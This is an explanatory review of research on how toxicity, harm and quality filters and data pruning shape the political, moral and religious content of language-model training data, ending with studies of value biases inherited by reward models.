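Developers turned to classifiers partly because a word list treats a slur, a quotation of the slur and a complaint about it alike. The most widely used classifier was Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that gives a short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw counts a comment as toxic if it is rude or unreasonable and would probably make people leave the conversation. Google will close the service on 31 December 2026. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied it.

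In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. This is probably because words for minorities often occur in abusive comments, so a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of abuse. Later studies found the same kind of error with reclaimed slurs and with counterspeech, in which someone answers a hateful remark. Perspective also often missed hatred expressed without offensive words, and it scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 but the same insult in English at 0.97.

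Counterspeech matters most here because it is moral argument. People who condemn an insult often repeat it, and a developer who removes their replies along with the insults loses the condemnation too. Hartmann and colleagues do not estimate how much counterspeech developers have lost this way.

They do describe how such losses go unnoticed. Among the papers they reviewed, 29 used Perspective to filter training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models. If a developer uses it for both, the filter removes any page that Perspective wrongly rates as toxic, and the model then gets a good toxicity score for not writing like that page. The exclusion is silent because the test repeats the filter's mistake and so can't reveal it.

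In a more recent audit, Stranisci and colleagues ran four harm filters and three guardrails (models that screen a finished chatbot's inputs and outputs) on sentences from Common Crawl. Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and noted what harm might come from keeping or removing each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged. That figure overstates the filters' general error rate, because the team chose many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed. The students also agreed with each other only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

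The same caution applies to the audit's figures for groups, which cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. Among these, the Shutterstock list flagged 77% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. These figures do not show what share of all text about transgender people the list removes.

The students marked 54 sentences to keep as political viewpoints and 17 to remove as politically slanted. The team doesn't break the 54 down by filter. Its printed example, an accusation that the Democratic Party uses asylum to bring in voters, passed all four filters, but all three guardrails classified it as unsafe.

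Guardrails are learned classifiers, so a developer could easily use one to filter training data. Of 257,210 sentences that no older filter had flagged, each guardrail classified between 3,921 and 10,800 as unsafe. Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, labeled 22.8% of the sentences it flagged as "politically sensitive". These are at most 1% of the 257,210 sentences, but the older filters would have left this political text in the training data.

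### Seven filters on the same text

The fullest comparison of harm filters, *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026), covers seven. The researchers drew five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl's August 2024 archive. They used software to find people's names and match them, through Wikipedia, to a database of 10.8 million people that lists their gender and origin. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people in the database. The researchers divided these people into men and women, and into Western and "post-colonial", a category that includes minorities such as African Americans.

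Five of the filters target harm. Two of these are word lists, the Shutterstock list and a list of slurs derived from the Hatebase database. The other three are classifiers: Perspective, the open program profanity-check, and the fastText classifier from Dolma, an earlier corpus from the Allen Institute for AI. The last two filters in the table are quality filters, which the researchers trained to recognise text like Wikipedia or like the Reddit-based OpenWebText. Each figure is the share of a group's mentions that a filter removed.

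| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's fastText | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality, Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
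| Quality, OpenWebText | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier's main finding is that filtering affects women most. This holds for the harm filters, except that post-colonial men and women tie under Perspective. Both quality filters affect men more, and they remove far more text. By the table's figures, women's share of mentions would fall from 21.5% to 21.2% after the Shutterstock list but rise to 24.7% after the OpenWebText filter. If a developer applied both and they acted independently, women's share would still rise, to about 24%.

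Stranisci and Hardmeier don't explain why men lose more under the quality filters, but they rule out the idea that those filters are removing harmful text about men. The Wikipedia-trained filter kept 85% of all sentences and more than 90% of those that a harm filter had flagged. The other quality filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. Because both filters kept flagged sentences at a higher rate than sentences overall, a developer can't rely on a quality filter to remove harmful text.

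Women's losses under the harm filters are easier to explain, because much of the gap probably comes from sexual content, which several of these filters are meant to remove. Among Western women whose mentions the filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not in the top five before filtering. Among post-colonial women, "model" entered the top five. The gap is therefore weak evidence about the loss of women's opinions. The database also covers people whom others write about, so the writers could be of any gender.

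The harm filters often flagged different sentences. Of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged, profanity-check flagged only 36%. The terms the Hatebase list matched most often were "slave", "married to", "blacks", "dykes" and "of white". A filter that removes sentences containing "slave" will remove some racist abuse, but also histories of slavery and abolitionist arguments. However, apart from the Shutterstock list, every harm filter removed less than 1% of each group's mentions. Quality filters could change the overall mix of moral views in a corpus much more than harm filters could.

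### Developers disclose less

Researchers can run these tests only on filters that developers publish or describe well enough to rebuild. Stranisci and Hardmeier also searched 55 technical reports on language models and training datasets, most of them found through public leaderboards, for descriptions of how harmful text was removed. They sorted what they found into eight strategies, from trusting authoritative sources such as Wikipedia to following an internal safety policy. For ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral, they found no mention of such filtering.

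The survey describes how developers became more open about filtering, then less so. Reports on early models such as BERT (2019) seldom considered harmful text. Later developers published their methods, and sometimes the data before and after filtering, as with C4. More recent reports tend to be vague. The report on Google's Gemma, for example, says only that the developers used rules and classifiers to remove "harmful or low-quality content". Stranisci and Hardmeier link the change to a shift in interest towards making models safe after pretraining.

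They give no yearly counts, and the newest reports in their table date from 2024. Some developers still publish a great deal, as the detailed accounts of Olmo 3 and Reflection AI's model show. But most of the audits described so far examined open filters, and the filters used for the most widely used closed models may behave differently.

### The left-right balance of training data

If filters regularly removed one side's politics, differently filtered corpora should differ politically. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* and found few, which is the strongest evidence against a large effect. They sampled between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of six datasets, excluding collections of code and mathematics. Two language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning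 or neutral, and one of them broke ties.

| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma3 | pretraining Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino3 | last part of Olmo 3's pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | pretraining Falcon2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | pretraining Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | instruction tuning of Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
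| DPO mix | preference tuning of Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones everywhere. The real gap may be larger, because in a test on US news articles the labelling models missed 41% of the left-leaning ones and 25% of the right-leaning ones.

To compare opinions in more detail, the team had another language model judge whether each document supported or opposed eight policies, such as restricting migration or expanding the welfare state. With $s$ supporting and $o$ opposing documents, a corpus's stance on a policy is

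$$S=\frac{s-o}{s+o},$$

which runs from −1 to 1. In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives a stance of 0.59.

The stances of the four pretraining corpora across the eight policies had an average correlation of 0.96, even though their developers had built them quite differently. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a list of 4.6 million blocked web domains, a score for suspicious words in web addresses, and rules for filtering documents and lines. Dolma3 depends much more on a learned quality score. Ceron and colleagues conclude that curation largely preserves a corpus's broad political orientation.

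They also tested the trained models' views with 239 statements from European voting advice websites, collecting 2,160 answers to each statement under varied wordings. The models' stances had an average correlation of 0.88 with those of their own training data. The exception was Pythia, whose correlation of 0.66 was not statistically significant, partly because it gave many invalid answers.

### How far the political evidence reaches

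The study makes it unlikely that the choice between these pipelines turns a left-leaning corpus into a right-leaning one. It is weaker evidence about the effect of filtering itself, because Ceron and colleagues compared finished corpora and had no unfiltered sample of the web. If every developer's filters had shifted the balance by the same amount, the corpora would still have similar political balances.

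The differences that do exist between the corpora don't suggest that more filtering favours the left. The two that the team calls least curated, the Pile and RefinedWeb, have higher ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning text than Dolma3 and Dolmino3. That runs against the hint in the high school audit that a quality filter gave lower scores to writing from Republican counties. But the comparison between corpora is weak evidence, since they also differ in their sources and dates.

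A correlation of 0.96 is also easier to reach than it sounds, because it rests on eight points and correlation ignores scale. If a filter halved every stance in a corpus, the correlation between the old and new stances would be exactly 1. Ceron and colleagues did find differences of scale, with the Pile and RefinedWeb differing significantly from both Olmo corpora on foreign policy and free-market economics.

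The correlation of 0.88 between data and models is consistent with models learning their politics from pretraining data, but it can't show that they do. The corpora are so similar that a model's stances would probably match another model's training data nearly as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues make no causal claim.

For moral diversity, the larger problem is that a measure of balance can't detect the loss of a rare view. Suppose a corpus has 400 documents in favour of restricting migration and 500 against, and ten of the 500 make a religious case for giving strangers sanctuary. The stance is −0.11. If a filter removes nine of those ten documents and nothing else, the stance becomes −0.10. The margin of error with 900 documents is about ±0.065, so the change would be too small to detect, even though the corpus would have lost 90% of the documents making the religious case.

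A similar pattern appears on a larger scale in an appendix to the study. The team counted slanted documents from 94 popular US news outlets, 74 of which they classed as left-leaning and 20 as right-leaning. Documents from the left-leaning outlets made up 1.09% of Dolma3 but only 0.10% of Dolmino3, the more selective collection that Olmo 3's developers used for the last part of pretraining. For right-leaning outlets, the share fell from 0.20% to 0.02%. Both groups lost about nine tenths of their share, but the left-leaning portion of the slanted documents fell only from 85% to 80%, so a comparison of the balance alone would miss most of the drop. Dolmino3 also draws on a different mixture of sources, so a filter may not have caused the drop.

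Some views have no clear place on the scale. The labelling models were asked to look for the language and positions of the two main US parties, and the "neutral" category combined centrist documents with documents that had no political content. A Confucian essay on duty to parents would probably count as neutral. A Catholic essay that defends both public healthcare and a ban on abortion could receive any of the three labels.

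Direct evidence also shows that the corpora differ in ways that eight stances do not capture. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained neural networks to identify which filtered web dataset a passage came from. The networks were surprisingly accurate, using subtle differences in formatting, vocabulary and content, and traces of those differences persisted in models trained on the data. These fingerprints show that datasets can match closely in politics and still differ in other ways, but they do not show that the datasets reflect different values, since formatting has no moral significance.

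The two fine-tuning datasets contain less political text than the pretraining corpora, but that text leans further left. Stances in the SFT mix are significantly stronger on five of the eight policies, and only 523 of its 144,927 sampled documents leaned right. Ceron and colleagues do not trace the cause, which could be the choice of sources, the style of the answers or how developers selected them.

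### Moral and religious content

No published audit appears to have directly measured the moral or religious content of a corpus before and after filtering. The C4 audit searched for mentions of Muslims, Jews and Christians and found a cluster of religious pages among those removed, but it didn't examine what those pages argued. Stranisci and colleagues name religion and political belief as subjects for future work.

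*Suri* (2024), a dataset for teaching models to write long texts that satisfy many instructions, did exclude religious text on purpose. Its source corpus contained a large amount of news and religious writing. To make the examples more varied, the developers dropped any article in which more than 0.05% of the words came from a dictionary of religious terms. Two such words were enough to exclude an article of 3,000 words. The developers disclosed this rule, but it shows how a filter meant to increase variety can remove nearly all writing from a religious point of view, along with secular criticism of religion.

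Other researchers have measured the moral outlook of the models themselves. They often use moral foundations theory, associated with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, which divides moral intuitions into values such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most models give more weight to care and fairness, and less to the other three, than people do. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found separate internal representations of all five values in models that had only been pretrained. Later training strengthened or weakened these representations but did not create them.

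Pretraining data is therefore a plausible source of the models' moral leanings, and filters help determine what that data contains. But neither study compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same text, so the tilt towards care and fairness could equally come from the web itself.

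## What experiments with filtered and pruned datasets show

Audits show what a filter removes. To learn what a model loses as a result, several teams have trained models on differently selected data and compared them. None measured moral outlook, but their results suggest how filtering would affect an uncommon moral view and whether a developer would notice its loss.

### Filtering the reference corpus by accident

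In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) tested whether a quality filter built from a reference corpus picks out web pages that resemble that corpus, as developers usually expect. They filtered RedPajama-V2 using reference corpora that included OpenOrca, a collection of questions with model-written answers, and KnowledgePile, web text gathered for its specialist knowledge. For each reference corpus, they fitted a classifier and then trained language models of 350 million parameters on smaller and smaller top-scoring slices of RedPajama-V2.

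As the slices shrank, the models generally improved on ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC science questions. Their predictions of the reference corpus improved only up to a point and then got worse, though they should have kept improving if the data was getting closer to that corpus. When the reference corpus was OpenOrca or KnowledgePile, models trained on small slices sometimes predicted it less well than a model trained on the unfiltered pool. Both measures kept improving only when the reference corpus was ARC-Easy itself.

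The explanation lies in what the score measures. An ideal classifier gives document $d$ the score

$$s(d)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(d)}{p_{\text{ref}}(d)+p_{\text{web}}(d)}=\frac{r(d)}{1+r(d)},\qquad r(d)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(d)}{p_{\text{web}}(d)},$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ and $p_{\text{web}}$ are the document's probabilities under the reference corpus and the web pool. A high score therefore requires a document to be likely in the reference corpus and unlikely on the web. If the developer keeps documents with $r(d)\ge\tau$, the kept data has the distribution

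$$p_{\text{kept}}(d)\propto \mathbf 1[r(d)\ge\tau]\,p_{\text{web}}(d)=\mathbf 1[r(d)\ge\tau]\,\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(d)}{r(d)}.$$

The effect is the same as deleting the most web-like part of the reference corpus and then searching for pages that resemble the rest.

An invented example makes this concrete. The last three columns show the mix that remains at three thresholds.

| Kind of text | Share of reference corpus | Share of web | Ratio $r$ | Keeping 53% | Keeping 23% | Keeping 3% |
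|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainers | 30% | 3% | 10 | 6% | 13% | 100% |
| News | 40% | 20% | 2 | 38% | 87% | 0% |
| Personal advice | 30% | 30% | 1 | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| Shops and spam | 0% | 47% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The loosest threshold removes only shop pages and spam, which brings the data closer to the reference corpus. The next threshold removes all the personal advice, although advice makes up almost a third of the text that the developer labelled good. A developer who had chosen the reference corpus partly for its moral advice would find no such advice in the filtered data.

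Nait Saada and colleagues found the same pattern in real data when they divided KnowledgePile into ten equal parts by classifier score. As they tightened the filter, the models became steadily better at predicting the top tenth and sharply worse at predicting the bottom tenth.

They consider this hidden filtering useful because reference text that resembles ordinary web pages is probably noisier. As evidence, they fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the top tenth of KnowledgePile, which raised its ARC-Easy score, while the same amount of text from the whole corpus did not. But this measures the quality of reference text by scores on a science quiz. A memoir about caring for a dying parent would do little to raise an ARC-Easy score, so the result doesn't show that a model is better without it.

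Importance sampling, by contrast, aims to reproduce the reference corpus. The version the team tested sorts documents into clusters, then samples from the web so that each cluster's share matches its share in the reference corpus. In the invented example, it would aim for 30% explainers, 40% news and 30% advice. In the experiment, its models predicted OpenOrca better than the classifier's models did but scored lower on ARC-Easy. A developer who chose between the two methods by that benchmark score would pick the classifier, which departs further from the reference corpus's mix of documents.

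Filtering twice also raised benchmark scores. The team used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the web pool, treated that 20% as a new reference corpus, and kept the top 1% according to a second classifier. A model trained on the 1% scored 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for one trained on the 20%, even though the 20% contained enough text to train on without repetition.

Finally, the team tested whether the score measures general quality. If it did, they reasoned, training on high-scoring text should also help a model predict low-scoring text. In a comparison using scrambled documents, models trained on collections with fewer of them mostly became better at predicting collections with more. The classifier's tiers showed no such pattern, which suggests that its score largely reflects similarity of style or subject. The models were small and the evaluation relied mostly on ARC-Easy, but the argument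 about ratios does not depend on model size.

### Encyclopaedia style and exam questions

A change of style alone can get a page past a filter. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* reports that web pages scored higher on average after a language model reworded them in the style of Wikipedia. A higher score changes the training data only if it moves a page across the filter's threshold. At the usual threshold of 3, FineWeb-Edu's classifier rejected the original but accepted the reworded version for about 7% of pages according to the paper's abstract, or 6% according to its detailed results. The figures for Nvidia's two classifiers were 5% and just over 7%.

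These shares are large given that FineWeb-Edu keeps just under 9% of FineWeb's text. Some of the reversals may reflect real improvement, because a language model can make a messy page clearer by rewording it. The experimenters call their figures approximate and warn that people with an agenda could reword their pages to get them into training data.

The experiment did not test moral or religious writing separately. If the result applies there too, a filter would be more likely to select an encyclopaedia entry about a doctrine than a sermon on it. A model trained on the entry would learn what believers hold but would have fewer examples of how a preacher persuades them.

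Text written as exam questions also scores well. In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) describe a family of French and English models from Inria, a French research institute. To see how filters treat benchmark material, they mixed 35 benchmark questions with their answers into 99,965 pages from FineWeb and ranked everything with four classifiers. Fifteen questions came from MMLU, ten from GSM8K (school mathematics) and ten from GPQA (difficult science).

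The DCLM classifier placed all 25 MMLU and GSM8K questions in its top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked them high, though less consistently. The Inria team's own classifier, which copies a language model's ratings of accuracy, clarity, grammar, depth and general usefulness, gave them no marked advantage. The difference probably comes from training data, since DCLM's examples of good text are mostly questions with direct answers.

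Three of the MMLU questions came from its moral scenarios section, so text about right and wrong can rank near the top, at least when it is a question with one correct answer. Three questions are too few to show more than that, and much moral writing does not come with a correct answer.

A filter that makes exam material more common in the training data can raise the benchmark scores that developers use to judge filters, regardless of what it removes. If a developer keeps the top 5% of web pages and a leaked benchmark question is on one of them, that question becomes $1/0.05=20$ times as common in the training data. Godey and colleagues found exact matches for 24% of MMLU's questions in the training data of Olmo 2, which used the DCLM classifier, and for 1% in that of Olmo 1, which used a different one. These figures are rough because the search also counted stock phrases that many exams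 share.

### Difficulty scores

Data pruning often uses a different kind of score, which measures how hard an example is for a model. It applies to classification, where every training example has a label. One widely used score is EL2N. A preliminary model trained on the dataset assigns a probability to each possible label, and the score is the distance between those probabilities and the right answer:

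$$\text{EL2N}(x,y)=\lVert p(x)-y\rVert_2,$$

where $p(x)$ is the list of probabilities and $y$ has a 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. With two labels, an example scores 0.14 if the model gives the correct one a probability of 90%, 0.71 at 50%, and 1.27 at 10%.

Sorscher and colleagues found in 2022 that when the subset is very small, keeping the hardest examples can backfire and easy examples may work better. The standard advice had been to keep the hardest examples, because a model was thought to learn little from easy ones. Coverage-centric selection, a method also from 2022, sorts examples into bins by difficulty and samples from each bin, so that the subset covers the whole range.

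A difficulty score cannot distinguish a mistake from a minority opinion. Suppose a dataset records whether people find certain actions acceptable, and the preliminary model has learned that 90% of annotators accept one of them. An example labeled "unacceptable" scores 1.27 whether the annotator misclicked or sincerely objects. Keeping only the easiest examples would remove the objection, and so would the common precaution of discarding the few hardest as probable errors.

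### Pruning and minority groups

Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, measured how pruning affects uncommon examples. They used ten datasets in which the label correlates with an irrelevant feature. In Waterbirds, for instance, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. A classifier can do well on average by relying on the background, but it will then fail on the few waterbirds shown against land. The team therefore reported worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of label and feature that the classifier gets wrong most often.

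One study measured the imbalance in a dataset as the largest value of $P(a\mid y)/P(a)$ over all labels $y$ and irrelevant features $a$. A value of 1 means that the labels and features are unrelated. When the study kept 10% of UrbanCars-C, a set of car pictures, the imbalance was 1.92 for a random subset, 1.54 for the hardest examples by EL2N score and 2.0 for the easiest. Hard examples often break the majority pattern, so keeping them increases minorities' share of the data.

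The effect on the trained classifiers was less consistent. The table gives worst-group accuracy for six of the ten datasets when the team kept 40% of the examples.

| Dataset | Random examples | Hardest by EL2N | Easiest by EL2N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (pictures) | 58.2% | 74.6% | 30.2% |
| MetaShift (pictures) | 73.8% | 78.5% | 58.6% |
| UrbanCars-A (pictures) | 16.8% | 23.2% | 7.2% |
| CelebA hair colour (pictures) | 58.9% | 38.3% | 79.0% |
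| CivilComments (text) | 77.4% | 63.0% | 43.2% |
| MultiNLI (text) | 60.5% | 46.0% | 46.0% |

The hardest examples did better than randomly chosen ones on six of the ten datasets, equally well on one and worse on three. Those three include both text datasets, so all six of the better results came from image datasets. The easiest examples did worse than randomly chosen ones on nine datasets.

Keeping hard examples also stopped helping when the subset was too small, at about 10% of the data on Waterbirds and 40% on CivilComments. Below those sizes, both average and worst-group accuracy fell sharply. The hardest examples include mislabelled and atypical ones, which dominate a tiny subset. Removing the hardest 3% improved the worst results on some datasets. Even with balanced groups, choosing the hardest examples from each group did no better than choosing at random, and sometimes did worse.

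Some scores ignore the labels and measure how typical an example is in an embedding space. Selecting data with these scores left the imbalance almost unchanged, at 1.92 to 1.93 for UrbanCars-C. Dharmasiri and colleagues therefore consider them a lower risk, though none of the selection rules based on them reliably improved worst-group accuracy.

Even unbiased pruning can hurt minority groups in a dataset. When the team pruned Waterbirds at random, models trained on very small subsets kept high average accuracy, but their worst-group accuracy fell substantially, probably because too few unusual pictures remained to learn from. A filter with no bias against a rare moral view could cause a similar loss by shrinking the dataset. The risk is smaller for pretraining corpora, where a view held by one writer in ten thousand may still fill many thousands of pages after a 90% cut.

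Pretraining text has no labels, so developers cannot apply EL2N to it directly. The closest equivalent is a perplexity filter, which keeps documents that a small language model predicts well. By analogy with the easiest-example results, such a filter would tend to drop text that departs from the usual pattern. But predicting the next word is a different task from classifying images, so the analogy is only weak evidence about how the filter would affect the moral views in the data.

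### Trade-offs between abilities

More direct evidence comes from language models. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of C4 and the Pile, both deduplicated. Their C4 was not filtered with the original word list. They filtered for quality with a classifier that Google had built for PaLM using Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites as the reference corpus, and for toxicity with Perspective. They also ran each filter in reverse, removing the highest-quality or the least toxic documents.

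The table compares models trained on filtered C4 with one trained on all of it. Figures are changes in question-answering performance.

| Filter | Data kept | All questions | Questions about books | Academic questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, loosest | 91% | +2.5% | −2.2% | +6.4% |
| Quality, strictest | 46% | +0.7% | −6.7% | +0.8% |
| Quality, reversed | 73% | −3.1% | +2.1% | −2.7% |
| Toxicity, loosest | 98% | +0.2% | +0.2% | +0.6% |
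| Toxicity, strictest | 61% | −2.7% | −1.4% | −0.3% |
| Toxicity, reversed | 92% | +1.7% | +3.8% | +4.9% |

Longpre and colleagues found that quality filtering improved average performance at every threshold they tried, although it left less data. The exception was questions about books, on which the model did worse as the filter tightened. An average gain of 0.7% included a loss of 6.7% on these questions. This is odd because books were part of the reference corpus and the classifier rated them among the best text in the Pile. The researchers could not explain the loss. One possible explanation comes from the ratio argument, which implies that a filter can remove web text resembling the more ordinary part of its own reference corpus.

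Toxicity filtering made the models produce less toxic text, but it also made them worse at recognising toxicity. The models that recognised it best were trained on data with the *least* toxic documents removed. A model apparently needs examples of insults and threats to learn to recognise them. The same may be true of other moral failings, which would be a problem for the proposal to leave every example of unwanted behaviour out of the training data.

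The two filters can also conflict. Both quality filtering and reversed quality filtering increased toxic output. In both corpora, documents with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than documents with low toxicity scores. Books, for example, contain well-edited prose along with profanity and sex. A developer who wants the training data to include literature's treatment of cruelty or desire may therefore find that a harm filter removes text that a quality filter keeps.

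Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the relevant task before testing it, so these differences survived further training. Cost limited them to one run per setting, so small differences could be due to chance. Some of the harm from toxicity filtering may also come from having less data rather than from the kind of data removed. They used Perspective both to filter the training text and to score the output, so the results on toxic output are partly circular.

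### A word list that removed a tenth of the data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) filtered training data to try to keep knowledge useful for biological weapons out of openly available models. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens from DCLM, followed by 50 billion tokens of more specialised text. They used all of this text for one model and filtered versions of it for others.

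The filter first checked documents against a list of 6,178 biology terms that a language model had extracted from scientific papers. Documents with two or more of these terms went to a trained classifier, which selected the ones to remove. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, which amounted to 8.42% of the main training documents and 9.36% of the specialised ones.

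After filtering, accuracy on multiple-choice questions related to biological threats fell from 43.0% to 35.4%. On a harder version of the questions, in which the model could not compare the options, it fell from 36.3% to 24.4%, about the level of chance. The average of four general benchmarks (MMLU and three tests of common sense or text comprehension) fell only from 56.1% to 55.5%. When the classifier was used on the specialised text, that average was 57.9%, higher than the unfiltered model's.

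Most of the text the strict filter removed was irrelevant. When the team used the classifier throughout and removed only documents it rated more likely than not to be relevant, the share removed from the main data fell from 8.42% to 0.94%. By that standard, almost nine in ten of the documents the word list alone removed were harmless. Even the two-stage filter on the specialised text removed a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave and a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament the pandemic cut short.

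O'Brien and colleagues report that non-technical writing about COVID-19 was a common type of error. Such writing includes much moral argument, such as whether governments should close churches or whom hospitals should treat first, so a filter aimed at virology could remove many people's reasoning about liberty and duty. The team did not count these documents and, as a precaution, did not release the removed data, so other researchers cannot easily count them either.

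### Why the benchmarks barely moved

One explanation is that little of value was lost. This is close to the view of EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that led the filtering work. In its *Deep Ignorance* blog post, the group was surprised that removing so much harmless data did so little damage, and concluded that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much. This explanation is plausible for widely discussed subjects, because the same information appears on many web pages and a model can often learn from one page what a filter removed from another.

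The other explanation is that the benchmarks don't test for what was lost, and the experiment supports this. The filtered models lost much of their specialist knowledge in one area, but their average score on general benchmarks fell by only half a point. The researchers could see the loss only because they had a test for that knowledge, and they had no similar test for arguments about lockdowns.

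The average of the four benchmarks would barely change if a model lost all its knowledge of philosophy, which is one of MMLU's 57 subjects. If a model that scores 45% on MMLU fell to 25% on philosophy, the score expected from guessing, its MMLU score would drop by about $20/57\approx0.35$ points, counting each subject equally, and the four-benchmark average would drop by about 0.09. Scores on LAMBADA, one of the four, differed by almost seven points between the two filtered models, so such a small change would be impossible to notice.

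Other experiments support the same conclusion. Longpre and colleagues found the loss on books because they reported results by area. They also cite two studies from 2021 in which removing toxicity, including by filtering data, made models worse at handling the language of underrepresented communities. Godey and colleagues at Inria selected text for general quality rather than educational value, and their models trailed others on benchmarks. But when a language model judged how well the models continued ordinary passages, the Inria versions trained with little instruction data tended to score higher than competing models. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that several of their technical choices may have lowered the benchmark scores, so this comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect.

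The second explanation is therefore better supported as an account of what benchmarks can detect. It does not show that any moral view has disappeared, because benchmark scores can stay stable whether a large amount of moral variety is lost or none at all.

This kind of loss could be hard to reverse with more training but easy to work around by putting the missing material in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of material that had been removed, and the models still knew less than the unfiltered one. But when the prompt included a relevant passage, the filtered models answered questions about it almost as well as the unfiltered model did. A model that had never learned Confucian arguments about family duty might similarly follow one that a user pasted in, but it would be unlikely to raise one itself.

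These results concern facts, and values may respond differently to filtering. O'Brien and colleagues also tested another team's models, trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist tampering better than unfiltered ones. They speculate that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies, such as following a particular set of principles. If they are right, a filter could remove most of what a model knows about Jain arguments for non-violence and leave its attitude to violence much the same. A questionnaire about the model's values would then show no change, even though the model knew fewer arguments.

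## Which values reward models favour

A reward model is easier to examine than a corpus because researchers can give it two answers that differ in one known respect and see which scores higher. Since 2025, several teams have used this method to test which values and opinions reward models favour. Their results are the most direct evidence of how any kind of learned filter treats moral outlook, although the teams scored answers to questions rather than web documents.

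### Agency and communion

Every reward model starts from an existing language model, called its base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether the base model's leanings survive training on preference comparisons. They chose ten open reward models from the top 40 on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. Six are built on models from Meta's Llama 3 family and four on models from Google's Gemma 2 family.

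The team had each reward model score one-word answers to 54 questions, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half the questions asked for the best thing and half for the worst. One-word answers let researchers score every candidate instead of relying on what a chatbot writes. In an earlier test, some of the same researchers had each model score its entire vocabulary. One Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and one Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons.

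To measure the difference, the team used lists of words that psychologists had sorted into two categories. Agency covers the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion covers relationships with other people, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". For each model and question, the team ranked the words by score and took the median rank of each category.

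On questions about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. A model that scored certain words highly whatever the question would not show this reversal. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

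Both the Gemma-based and the Llama-based models favoured communion over agency overall, but the Gemma-based models did so more strongly. Among the ten highest-scoring words, the Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The team repeated the test with word lists for the five moral foundations. On questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the result for care clearly reversed on questions about the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher on both kinds of question, which looks more like a preference for the words than for the values.

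### The base model as the source

If reward models inherit these leanings, their base models should have them too. Christian and colleagues therefore looked at the probabilities that two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, gave to 82 of the nouns as answers. They found the same split between agency and communion in both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions.

They then compared the two families over their whole shared vocabulary. If Gemma gives a word probability $p$ and Llama gives it probability $q$, the word's score is

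$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p).$$

A positive score means Llama is more likely to give that answer. The first factor keeps the list from being dominated by words that neither model would use. To check the measure, the team trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty", and the measure picked out all ten.

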